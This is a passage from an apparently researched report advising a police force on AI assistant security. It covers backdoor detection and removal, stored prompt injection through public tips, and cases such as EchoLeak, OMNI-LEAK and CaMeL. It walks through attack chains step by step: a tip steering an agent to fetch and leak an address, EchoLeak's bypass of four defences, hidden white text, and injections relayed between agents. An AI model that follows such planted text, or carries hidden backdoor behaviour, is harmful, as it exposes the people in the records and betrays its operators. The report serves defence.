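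The scanner also has little evidence to use if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their method trains a second model, assumed to be clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

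The method produces a ranked list of prompts, and a person must judge whether they reveal a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the top ten entries from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant prompts come first. The score was 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter and 0.34 for a reconstruction of a Sleeper Agents model, compared with about 0.01 by chance. However, the researchers had deliberately included some prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a trigger such as an arbitrary case number.

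A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs in the Sleeper Agents models with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. A probe works as an alarm during use, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Its false alarm rate depends on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. If an agent took 10,000 ordinary actions a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms.

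Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a detector that compares a fine-tuned model with its original and flags unusual activity. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, mainly because the data used to define normal activity didn't match the agent's real work.

| Method | Access it needs | Detection | False alarms |
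|---|---|---|---|
| Guard models on training data | The training data | 0% to 69% of poisoned samples | 0% to 52% of clean samples |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors | None on 13 clean models |
| Activation matching | The weights and a clean comparison model | Ranks suspicious prompts | No single rate |
| Probes | Internal activity while the model runs | AUROC above 99% on Sleeper Agents models | Depends on the threshold |
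| Watch the Weights | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and typical clean data | 100% of triggered tasks | 97% to 100% of clean tasks |

The percentages are not directly comparable, since some count models and others count tasks or training samples.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a defender must know the attacker's goal. Models contain countless harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for it, so a search for any hidden rule will produce many false alarms. Microsoft's clean result on 13 models is weak evidence against this.

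A police force has an advantage here because it knows which behaviours it fears most: searches outside the case, unexpected outgoing messages and altered records. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested detection methods on roughly 800 backdoored models, giving the defender both the weights and the behaviour of concern. One simple method, which tries possible trigger words and ranks them by how often they cause that behaviour, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Even with this information, no method reliably exposed every backdoor.

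### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

If detection is unreliable, a police force could still try to remove any backdoors from the model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

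Across 115 experiments with agents that could delete files, transfer money or send data out, the first step removed about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed nearly all the rest. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to carry on with its task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

These results are much more encouraging than those for ordinary fine-tuning, but I would be cautious about relying on the method. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters. When a model contained several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. In some runs the attacker's trigger survived the first step and set off the defender's planted action instead. The defender also can't confirm success, because they never knew the original trigger. The method could be a sensible extra precaution for a supplier with the skills to use it,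 but a police force shouldn't accept it as proof that a model is clean.

### Accidental weaknesses and known cases

Some models behave worse in response to particular words, although nobody seems to have planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the security company's tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of who the code was for and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all.

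When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share of the model's code with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, from 19% when the prompt had no such description. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. Another AI model graded the code. On a sample of 85 pieces of code that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

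CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate these words with negative things, and that this association affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question.

The small size of the effect is consistent with an accident. The planted backdoors above usually make a behaviour that almost never happens happen almost always, whereas the Tibet prompt raised an existing failure rate by about eight percentage points. This isn't proof, since an attacker might choose a small effect for deniability. A police force can't establish intent from outputs alone, and for most purposes it doesn't need to, because an assistant that makes more mistakes about one neighbourhood or ethnic group is unfit for police work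 whether the cause is sabotage or careless training. A shift this small is also hard to find by chance. A tester would first have to suspect the word, then run roughly 400 prompts with it and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a model backdoor in a police or government deployment. Matsuoka reviewed evidence on AI agents in general up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant backdoor spread through many systems and a trigger then set off widespread damage. He did find evidence for the separate parts of this sequence, mostly from laboratories. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor is hard to notice and an agency that uses a hosted model can't scan it for one.

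### What acceptance tests can and can't show

Before the force accepts its assistant, it will presumably run test tasks and count the failures. Suppose it runs 3,000 and sees none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.001, so the force can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

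This is useful, but the figure holds only if the tests resemble the real work and don't all repeat the same few situations. The same arithmetic applies to Microsoft's scanner, which raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The calculation provides almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. If a trigger consists of two unrelated terms that each appear in one test out of 30,000, both will appear together about once in a billion tests. The chance that any of the 3,000 tests includes the trigger is about three in a million. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the force would need 3 billion tests, which would take more than 800 years at 10,000 a day. The attacker can activate the backdoor deliberately by putting both terms in an email.

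Real backdoors are sometimes less exact than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often works. In their smallest model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also activate a backdoor. But even if near misses made activation a thousand times more likely, 3,000 tests would have only a 0.3% chance of setting off the backdoor. An attacker can also make accidental activation rarer by using a trigger in several parts.

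The force would therefore do better to vary the conditions an attacker might plausibly choose than to run more random tests. It can set the system's clock to future dates, use the real connector names and permission levels with a database of invented records, and run long conversations as well as single questions. Matsuoka stresses that tests in a chat window can't certify the same model inside an agent, because the tools and permissions may themselves be the trigger. Varying the conditions could expose a backdoor tied to a date or a connector, but would almost certainly miss one tied to an arbitrary phrase.

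### Hosted and self-run models

The force can use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's servers, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

With a hosted model, the force can't scan the weights, attach a probe or try to remove a backdoor. It also relies on the supplier to tell it when the model changes. The supplier also doesn't need a backdoor to keep the records it receives, as Matsuoka observes. But a large supplier probably has more security staff than a police department, and can run these checks for the force.

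If the force runs the model itself, it can do all these checks. If it also cuts the model off from the internet, a backdoor can't send data to an outside server, though the agent can still damage any record it has permission to change. The force also has to trace the model's history, and several parties may have handled the files on a public repository. Malicious code in the files is a separate danger that a scan for backdoors doesn't cover. Microsoft also hasn't shown that its scanner works on very large models such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, almost 50 times as many as the largest model in the scanner's tests.

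A large agency with specialists gets more assurance from running its own model in isolation. A small department that can't maintain one securely may be better off with a hosted model and a strict contract.

### What a buyer can ask for

The FBI can't yet sanction agencies for failing to meet the supply-chain controls in its security policy, so a police force that wants evidence about a model's history has to ask for it in the contract.

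The check should start with records of which base model the product uses, who fine-tuned it, where the fine-tuning data came from and who altered the model afterwards. These records narrow down who could have inserted a backdoor. But they won't reveal 250 poisoned web pages among the billions of words a developer collected, and a dishonest supplier can falsify the records.

When a supplier digitally signs its model files, the police force's software can check that the files match the signature before loading them. This catches files that someone has swapped or altered since the signing. It doesn't catch a backdoor created earlier by poisoned training data, because the signature will still be valid. With a hosted model, the force never receives the files and has to rely on the supplier's word that it checked them.

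The contract should also fix the version of the model and require notice before any change, since test results apply only to the version tested. The force should test the model again after any further fine-tuning, new connector or wider permissions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that researchers have built backdoors that fine-tuning activates, so a model could pass every test and then become harmful when the force adapts it to local reports. The supplier should say which scanner it used on which version, and what that scanner is known to miss.

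These checks can't rule out a backdoor, so the force should set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that it has one. If an attacker emails the trigger to the tip line and the assistant tries to copy the database, the query quota will slow it down and it won't be able to open the gang file. If it has no outgoing channel, it also can't send the records out. Boisvert and colleagues point out that where a network blocks outside connections, a backdoor could still delete data, change permissions or send email through an approved connector, so the assistant shouldn't have those powers either.

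Rules that track untrusted text, such as those in SEAgent, may help less against backdoors. If the trigger is in the officer's own question, no untrusted text is involved, so the rules have nothing to block.

Access limits can't stop a backdoored assistant from giving misleading answers. With only read permission, it could leave a warrant out of its summary whenever a certain name appears. Officers need to check the record itself before they act on a summary or on the lack of a warning in one.

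## How text in a record can take over the agent

A stranger can misdirect an agent even if its model has no backdoor. The stranger only has to write something the agent will read later, and can do so because police forces invite the public to write to them.

### Why the model can't keep instructions and data apart

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language most programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a box meant for something harmless, such as a surname. A poorly written program inserts that text directly into its own command, and the database runs the attacker's fragment along with the rest.

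The standard fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the surname goes, and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the attacker typed as a surname to search for, rather than as part of the command, and finds no match.

A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Software can put markers around a witness statement to label it as data, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to treat the marked text differently, but does not guarantee that it will.

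In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns developers against treating the two attacks as the same problem. Current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be stopped as thoroughly as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI said in the same month that some attacks of this kind on AI browsers may never go away.

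David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Passing the officer's identity to the database stops an ordinary confused deputy attack, but it doesn't stop this kind, because the identity is genuine and the unwanted request comes from the text of a record. The NCSC advises assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. If an institution can't accept the risk that remains after it has limited those tools, a language model may be the wrong choice.

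A police force that is fully protected against SQL injection can still be vulnerable to malicious instructions in its records. Its database can safely store a tip containing such instructions because it handles all the text as data. The text becomes dangerous only when an agent retrieves it.

### One tip, from the web form to the tool call

In the fictional police force, an attack could go like this:

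1. A man submits a tip through the force's public web form. Most of it is a believable account of a burglary, but one paragraph addresses the assistant instead of the police.
2. The tip-line software saves the whole text in the records system and links it to the burglary case.
3. Three weeks later, a detective asks the assistant to summarise the case. The assistant retrieves the tip along with the witness statements.
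4. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and produces a tool call that the detective never asked for, such as a search for a particular woman's address.
5. The connector runs the search with the detective's permissions, and the database returns the address.
6. The model writes a normal summary, and the address leaves by whatever route the assistant has.

Security researchers call this stored prompt injection, because the text stays in a database until someone's request retrieves it. The attacker doesn't have to know which officer will make that request or when.

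The sixth step is difficult in this force because the assistant has no email tool. It could still put the address into a draft report, and if the detective files the report without noticing, everyone who receives it gets the address. With an email tool, the assistant could send the address in a second tool call. If it could edit records, the fourth step could be an edit instead of a search, such as marking a stolen car as recovered.

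The attack can also succeed without any tool call. Text planted in a record might lead the model to leave an alibi out of the summary, and no permission system would flag the omission.

Several access controls would miss the search for the woman's address, because the detective is allowed to look up addresses and one record is far below the hourly quota. A log that records only the login would attribute the search to the detective. Restricting the assistant to the case the detective has open would stop the search, unless the woman is part of that case.

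Police also keep records for years. If instructions planted in a tip fail to take over the current assistant, they stay in the file, and a later assistant that reads them may have more tools.

### Other hostile text that police have to read

Police often can't tell an agent to ignore email from outside, as a company can, because much of their job is reading what suspects and strangers have written.

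| Source | Who can put text in it | Why police can't simply refuse or clean it |
|---|---|---|
| Seized phones and computers | The suspect, and anyone who sent him a message | Investigators have to preserve the evidence as they found it |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone, including people forging a colleague's address | The public and other agencies report crimes this way |
| Web pages and social media | The page's owner, and often anyone who comments | Suspects and witnesses post there |
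| Court filings | Lawyers, and people who represent themselves | The force has no power to edit them |
| Records from other forces | Whoever wrote to the other force | Investigations cross boundaries, and officers tend to trust these records |

Seized devices are a particular risk because a suspect who expects arrest can plant instructions for an agent on a phone. An extraction may contain hundreds of thousands of messages, so a detective would want an agent to read them.

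An officer who looks at the source may also miss the hostile text. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, hid instructions in a blog post as white text on a white background, as in the Notion attack. They measured how often an agent summarising the post leaked a secret from an internal knowledge base. The attack's success rate ranged from 72.4% with Grok 4 to zero with several other models, including GPT-5 nano.

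Larger models weren't reliably safer. The attack worked 10.1% of the time on a version of Llama 4 with 402 billion parameters and 1% of the time on an OpenAI model with 21 billion. Rall and colleagues tried each wording only once and added no defences beyond the models' own training, so these rates are for the models alone, not a finished product. Several of the models they tested are now old.

An attacker can also put instructions in a link's title and description, rather than on the page itself, because many assistants load these automatically to make a preview. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress*. In 480 runs with a small model of 7 billion parameters, the agent sent out secret data about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of those leaks because the answer was an ordinary summary of the page.

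The 89% figure is a poor guide to the risk in a police system, since the test used a weak model and placed the secret directly in the text the model was processing. The failure of the output checks is more worrying, because a detective cannot tell from a good summary whether the assistant also sent something to a stranger.

### Trend Micro's database agent

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, an agent that the security company Trend Micro built to study attacks on agents that query databases. Pandora classifies the user's question, writes an SQL query, runs it and summarises the result. A language model does every step except running the query. Pandora's test database held customers' own records alongside restricted ones, such as employee records.

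The first attack targeted query generation. Pandora's standing instructions barred users from the restricted tables, and a direct request for employee records failed. The attacker, who had an ordinary account, got the agent to reveal the name of the employee table. He then supplied several invented questions and answers in which that table appeared to belong to him. The model followed the pattern in these examples and wrote a query for the restricted records.

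This attack requires an account, so a dishonest officer could carry it out more easily than a stranger. It worked because the rule against opening the table was only in the prompt and not in the database.

In the second attack, a customer put hostile text in a field such as feedback or delivery instructions. When a customer service worker later asked for that customer's purchases, the model received the text while summarizing the results. Instead of a summary, it wrote a fake security notice from the company's IT department, with a disguised link to a malicious site, and the agent emailed it to staff. In a police force, such an email would come from a system that officers already use and trust.

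The third attack poisoned the search index. Many agents search by meaning as well as by exact words. To do this, software converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. Pandora stored these embeddings with the matching text. An attacker could submit a document with a title that resembled a likely request, and the store would return its text to anyone who asked a similar question.

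Poisoning the index gives an attacker more reach than planting a hostile tip in one case file. A tip with a title about catalytic converter thefts could turn up whenever any officer asked about such thefts. Deleting the tip from the database might not help if the index kept its own copy.

Park gives no success rates, so these tests show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work. Pandora was also Trend Micro's own creation, and a commercial product may have better protection.

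### OMNI-LEAK and teams of agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work on a team of agents. An orchestrator agent takes the user's question and passes parts of it to specialists. One specialist queries a database and another sends emails.

The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' Social Security numbers. Only privileged users could open the private table, and the system enforced this outside the model. When an unprivileged user asked a question, the database agent couldn't detect that the private table existed.

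The attacker got around this by exploiting a privileged user's access. She put her text in the public table, in the department name field. When a privileged user asked an innocent question that happened to retrieve that row, the database agent read the text, fetched the Social Security numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them. The orchestrator gave the job to the email agent. Her text steered all three agents even though the access control worked as designed.

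The department name field accepted text of any length, although it looked like a structured field. A police force that restricts its assistant to structured fields should check that each one rejects ordinary sentences.

Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one for an attacker who knew the layout of the database and one for an attacker who didn't. They combined these with five innocent questions and three sizes of database and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right email address.

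| Model | Questions per successful leak, attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, no leaks on the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The ranges cover the three databases. Keeping the layout secret helped only a little. Database size made no consistent difference, but the largest database had just 100 rows per table, so we can infer almost nothing about one with 4 million records.

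Claude Sonnet 4's clean result didn't hold in a version without the email agent, where the attack tried to copy the private data into the public table instead. In that version, the model leaked data on between one in 500 and one in 78 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had taught it to avoid unfamiliar email addresses but had done less to stop it from copying data between tables.

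Mixing models was also risky. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the database agent, the system leaked data once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model paraphrased the attacker's instruction, which removed the signs that might have made the stronger one refuse. A police force that uses a cheaper, weaker model to query its database and a stronger one to respond to officers may therefore get roughly the security of the weaker one.

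The attacks were fairly conspicuous. On the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of innocent questions correctly without an attack but only about 62% to 65% with hostile text present, so some users would presumably have complained.

Naik and colleagues estimate that an attack that works only once in 500 tries could leak the data of a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day and that every question retrieves the hostile text. Under those assumptions, the chance of at least one leak in the five days is about 63%. In the fictional force, most of the 10,000 daily actions would not retrieve a particular tip. If three requests a day did, the first leak would take about 167 days on average at the same rate.

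### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. An attacker could make Copilot leak data from an employee's messages and files by sending that employee one email. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. The attack started when the victim later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as the rules on leave.

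Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack passed four defences:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection, but the email read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned Copilot.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- Without a click, a link sends nothing. The attacker had Copilot include an image instead, which the chat window tried to load automatically from an address containing the stolen data.
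- The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service was on the approved list and would fetch an outside address on request.

The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a summary by the company's researchers, states that the attack could expose anything in the text Copilot was using, including the chat history and any files it had fetched, and that the default settings left most organisations at risk.

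Nobody has found evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that no customers were affected, and the GCVE vulnerability database entry (2025) includes a US government assessment from June 2025 that lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its type because it targeted a real product, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

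Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because Microsoft counted effects beyond Copilot itself. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, but for about four months they were running a product with a known flaw that they couldn't see or fix.

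Matsuoka describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the tool search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeat of a controlled test. Since the request came from OpenAI's servers, it might not have appeared in any log on the victim's own network. A police force that uses a hosted assistant might also have no record of such an attack in its own logs.

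### Current attack success rates

The newest models resist these attacks much better than the ones in OMNI-LEAK. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect attacks, which arrive in third-party material, succeeded against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% succeeded against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may do less well against attacks of a different kind.

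Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs a benchmark that covers models from several developers. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which were the best of any model on the benchmark. Gray Swan is not wholly separate from the developers, since staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote its paper on a public attack competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), along with staff from the British and American governments' AI institutes.

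VentureBeat, a technology news site, has published Anthropic's figures for two earlier models with and without safeguards, meaning extra protections around the model.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 1 | Not specified | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 1 | Not specified | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% |
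| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Not specified | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Not specified | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
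| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |

Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different attacks on different tasks, so a buyer can't use them to choose between the two. No comparable rate for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 appears to be public.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, while a single attempt through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. By the same rule of thumb as for acceptance tests, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, and that limit applies only if the 129 resemble the ones that matter.

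None of these tests used a police records system. A supplier that quotes one of these rates should be able to state the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards. The force should then repeat the test with its own connectors and invented records.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 0.5% success rate and 1,000 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. At the same rate, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts. At 0.2%, which is close to the best published rates, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 86%.

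An attacker can make a thousand attempts with a single tip. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so the attacker gets another try each time the assistant reads the tip. If it reads the tip three times a day, that makes about 1,100 tries in a year.

But independence is a strong assumption, and the published results don't fit it. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other one-attempt and repeated-attempt rates come from the sources above.

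| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because the average success rate combines easy targets with hard ones. Suppose that 5% of an agent's tasks have a weakness that an attack exploits one time in ten, and the other 95% have none. The average success rate is 0.5%, but even after 1,000 attempts on each task, the attacker succeeds only on the weak 5%.

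This is only partly reassuring for a police force. Its assistant may do the same few tasks thousands of times a day, and if one of them is vulnerable, an attacker will get through far sooner than the average rate suggests.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts can be more likely to succeed. A stranger who writes to the tip line gets little feedback, because the assistant doesn't reply to him. But if he knows or guesses which commercial model the force uses, he can buy access to the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise on it at home, then send the force only the message that worked. Practising on the live system is riskier, since a run of odd tips or failed tool calls could alert the force if someone is looking for them.

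## Separating trusted commands from untrusted text

An attacker with a copy of the assistant can practise against its defences, so a police force needs to know what each defence depends on. One kind of defence trains the model to resist hostile text, or filters the text before the model reads it. This works only as long as a model judges the text correctly. The other kind builds the system so that hostile text can't determine the agent's next action, even if a model misjudges the text.

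### Training and filtering

The papers that introduced most training and filtering defences reported that almost no attacks got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether such results hold up. It argued that the usual test is too easy because it reuses a fixed list of known attacks, while a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

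The researchers automated this process with a program that proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and wrote new variants of the best ones. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

They tested 12 defences. Two of these target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The other ten target prompt injection:

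| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted text apart from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags hostile text | Over 90% |
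| PIGuard | A separate detector flags hostile text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But the defences did much better on easier tests. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%.

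Many of the successful texts looked like harmless, ordinary office rules, such as a note that an extra step must come before the task. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine messages, because police files contain many instructions from one person to another.

A hostile tip probably has a lower chance of taking over a police assistant than the 90% in these tests. The attackers had large computing budgets, and the automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who writes to a tip line gets no score and no reply, unless he practises on a copy of the assistant. The tests also used models from 2025, and newer ones resist hostile text better without any added defence. But a supplier's near-zero failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that its assistant would resist an attacker who adapts.

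Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider them limited but useful, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Much of the hostile text that reaches a police force will probably be copied from the internet by people who know nothing about its systems. A filter can also alert the force to a possible attack. The force should send flagged tips to a person instead of deleting them, as some will come from genuine witnesses.

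A filter can't justify giving the agent more powerful tools, however, because an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get a tip past it.

### How CaMeL handles a public tip

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 and designed it on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes fool a model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how the system divides the work. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

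Suppose a detective in the fictional force asks for a draft summary of the burglary case, and the case includes the tip with a hidden request for a woman's address. CaMeL would handle it like this:

1. The planning model receives the detective's request and descriptions of the tools. It has not received the tip or any other record.
2. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the records in this case, have the quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary in a draft.
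3. The interpreter fetches the records and labels them with their sources, including the public tip line, and with who may read them.
4. The quarantined model reads the records. The hostile paragraph may fool it, but it can only return text.
5. The interpreter labels the summary as partly derived from a public tip.
6. Before the drafting tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the force's policy. The policy lets this detective receive a draft based on a tip, so the tool runs.

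The search for the woman's address never happens because the program didn't contain one before the interpreter fetched the tip, and the quarantined model's output can't add one. Computer scientists call this property control flow integrity, meaning that the attacker can't add actions to the plan.

A less careful request shows why the labels matter. Suppose the force gives the assistant an email tool, and the detective asks it to find the number plate in the tip, look up the owner and email the details to the officer whom the tip mentions. The planning model can write that program without reading the tip. But the stranger chose both the plate and the email address, and the address may be his own. An earlier design of Willison's, the dual LLM pattern, also kept the planner away from untrusted text, but it would have sent the email. CaMeL's labels let the interpreter treat each value differently:

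| Value | Where it came from | What the force's policy might say |
|---|---|---|
| Number plate | The public tip | Search for it, provided it has the format of a plate |
| Owner's name and address | Vehicle records, using a plate from the tip | Show them to the detective, and send them only to approved staff |
| Email address | The public tip | Stop and ask the detective |

The stranger can still choose which car the police look up, so he could send them to an innocent person's home. But he can't have the owner's details sent to himself unless the detective approves.

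The planning model never needs to read the records, so a police force could use a hosted model as the planner and keep the quarantined model and the data on its own machines. Willison notes that the quarantined model can also be smaller, because extracting a number plate is easier than writing a program. The separation should also help against some model backdoors. If an attacker emails a trigger to the tip line, it reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools, but a trigger in the detective's own request would still reach the planner.

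CaMeL has to treat the user's request as trusted. If a detective pasted a suspect's message into the request, the planning model would process that message as part of its instructions.

### Teams of agents

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. But CaMeL was built for one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, pass work to one another.

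In one example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The coordinator gets the applicants' details from a database agent, has a quarantined model summarise them, and passes the summary to a messaging agent. An attacker has planted text in the database. The coordinator and the database agent treat this text as data and follow their plans. But the coordinator puts the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, which treats everything in that request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner reads the attacker's text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

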